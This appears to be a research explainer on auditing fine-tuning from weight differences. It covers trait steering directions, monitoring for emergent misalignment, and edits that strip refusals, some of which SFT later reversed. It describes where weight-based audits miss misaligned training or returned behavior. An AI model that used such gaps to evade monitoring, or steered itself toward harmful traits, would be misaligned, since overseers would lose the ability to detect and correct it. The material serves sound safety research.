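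Measuring from the wrong starting model can also change the result. Suppose a developer started from fine-tune B, and purely harmful training then added (4, 2, 4). The displacement from B gets a score of 1. The displacement from the original starting model is (6, 0, 5), the sum of one harmful and one non-harmful prototype, and its score is 0.5. The earlier, ordinary training would make the harmful stage look only half as harmful.

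These references cover only kinds of training that someone thought to look for. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) try to avoid this limit by looking for hidden capabilities and risks in weight differences, without access to the training data. Bao and colleagues adapted the paper's method of splitting an update into singular directions and obtained AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.66. This is weak evidence about the original method because the adaptation covered only two kinds of LoRA-trained matrix and addressed a narrower question.

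### Building a direction for a trait

Contrastive weight steering starts from a behavior and looks for the weight change that produces it. A researcher tells a model to show a trait, such as flattering the user, and collects its answers to simple questions. The researcher removes the instruction and fine-tunes the model on the answers, which gives weights θ₊. A second fine-tune, on answers written under the opposite instruction, gives θ₋. The direction is

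w = θ₊ − θ₋

Both models start from the same weights, so w is also the difference between their task vectors. If A shows the trait and B its opposite, w = (4, 2, 4) − (2, −2, 1) = (2, 4, 3). Subtraction removes whatever the two fine-tunes learned in common, such as the subject or format of the questions. The researcher can strengthen or weaken the trait by adding a positive or negative multiple of w to the starting model, or to another model fine-tuned from it.

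Researchers compared weight steering with steering activations along the persona vectors described earlier. On tests of flattery that differed from the training questions, weight steering worked better, especially at changing the content of answers and not just their tone. On multiple-choice questions about ethical decisions, adding an "evil" direction to the weights carried over better to direct answers than adding one to the activations. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, activation steering more often produced a final answer that contradicted the reasoning, although the results depended heavily on the prompt format.

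Another experiment began with a model trained never to refuse math questions. The researchers wanted it to refuse harmful requests written as math problems, but built the steering direction from only a narrow set of blatantly harmful requests. Weight steering restored refusals on the disguised requests, while activation steering based on the same data did not. Mixing refusals into the training also worked surprisingly well, so steering isn't always necessary. The researchers tested for side effects only with narrow multiple-choice questions, which could miss damage to written answers.

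One can use the same direction, w, to monitor training by subtracting the weights before training from those after it and taking the cosine of the difference with w. With a few exceptions, fine-tunes on data known to cause emergent misalignment had higher cosines with an "evil" direction than control fine-tunes did. The method worked better with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

This monitoring doesn't require a prompt that makes the model misbehave, so it could in principle detect a trait before it appears in use. But the direction comes from examples that people recognized as bad, so it may not match subtler misalignment. It would also miss bad behavior that arises from a model's reasoning during use when training hasn't made its character worse.

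### When the direction misses the behavior

The results depend on how one builds the direction. Nadaf used the gradient of a misalignment score at the starting weights as the direction. The weight changes of three misaligned models had cosines of only 0.0028 to 0.0037 with this gradient, lower than the cosine for a first training step on harmless chat.

This comparison is between the end of harmful training and the first step of harmless training, so it doesn't show that finished harmful and harmless fine-tunes look alike. The gradient describes the effect of small moves from the starting point, and a long run can leave the region where it applies. The effect can also be large when the cosine is low, because for short moves the change in the score is the cosine multiplied by the lengths of the gradient and the displacement, either of which can be large.

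Nadaf also trained models on insecure code and on the same code presented as educational. The misalignment score rose by an average of 39.5 nats with the first dataset and 35.0 with the second. The slope of a prompt's score along the first training step predicted fairly well how much that score rose in later training, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. The prediction was nearly as good when the first step came from the other dataset, so the slope mainly measured how easily either kind of training could move the score on each prompt.

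The models' answers didn't separate the two datasets as expected either. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after the educational version. The runs barely differed in behavior, which may be part of the reason the weights don't distinguish them.

Edits to the weights also failed. Before any harmful training, Nadaf found a few activation directions that distinguished reckless from careful personas. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior in its training data. Preventing the weights from changing along the corresponding directions left 26.6% of answers misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the restriction.

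Nadaf then tried to remove the misalignment after training by subtracting the part of the weight change that matched these directions. That part was only 0.3% of the total, and subtracting it didn't reduce misalignment. The tests used one simple way to translate activation directions into weight directions, so another translation might work. Still, the results show that a direction can matter in activations without identifying the weight change that produces it.

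### Behavior can return while the edit remains

The experiment by Glass and colleagues exposes a different weakness of weight-based audits. Fine-tuning barely reversed their edits to the weights, as described earlier, but it could still bring back the original behavior. The table gives the average share of harmful requests that their five models refused before and after an edit meant to stop refusals:

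| Stage | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Original models | 90% |
| After the edit | 6% |
| After the edit and SFT | 61% |
| After the edit and RL | 7% |

Only about 0.1% of the SFT examples contained refusals, yet most of the original behavior returned. In SOLAR-10.7B, refusals fell from 60% to 4% after the edit and rose to 62% after SFT.

Fine-tuning undid at most 0.79% of an edit in any of 20 runs, as measured by the projection formula for movement towards a target. The runs also included an edit that made answers shorter. Fine-tuning changed the weights 2.9 times as much along the edited direction as along random directions. But on average these changes had a cosine of only 0.071 with the original pattern of weights along the edited direction, so only about 0.5% of their squared length pointed towards restoring that pattern.

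A related measure of reversal correlated at 0.23 with the return of the behavior. With 20 runs, the 95% interval is about −0.24 to 0.61, so a moderate relationship is still possible. Glass and colleagues didn't identify the other changes that restored the behavior, or test whether the edited direction still controlled refusals after fine-tuning. An auditor who checked only for the edit would have found it intact in models that again refused most harmful requests.

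### What an auditor needs

The auditor needs the exact checkpoint where the training in question began. In OLMo 2 1B, RL moved the weights far less than supervised training did. If the moves from the model's training stages are roughly perpendicular, RL accounts for only about 0.1% of the squared length of the displacement from the base model. An auditor who tried to study RL by comparing only the base and final models would be measuring almost entirely the effect of supervised training.

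Comparison runs show which parts of a displacement are common to ordinary training. They should start from the same model, use similar settings, and include harmless training run to completion. Several runs of each kind are better than one. Kawamoto and colleagues found a cosine of 0.424 between independent runs, which means that about 42% of the squared length of one displacement is shared. Averaging eight runs cuts the part specific to each run to one-eighth of its squared length, which raises the shared fraction to about 85%. This may be why Bao and colleagues needed only four to eight references of each kind to nearly match the results of their full set of 16.

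To draw a conclusion about behavior, the auditor also needs a labeled direction, built from models whose behavior someone has tested. The label should cover only what the tests showed. A direction built from models that comply with harmful requests can support the claim that another model's training resembled training for such compliance. Later training may have changed that model's answers, though, so the auditor has to run it to find out.
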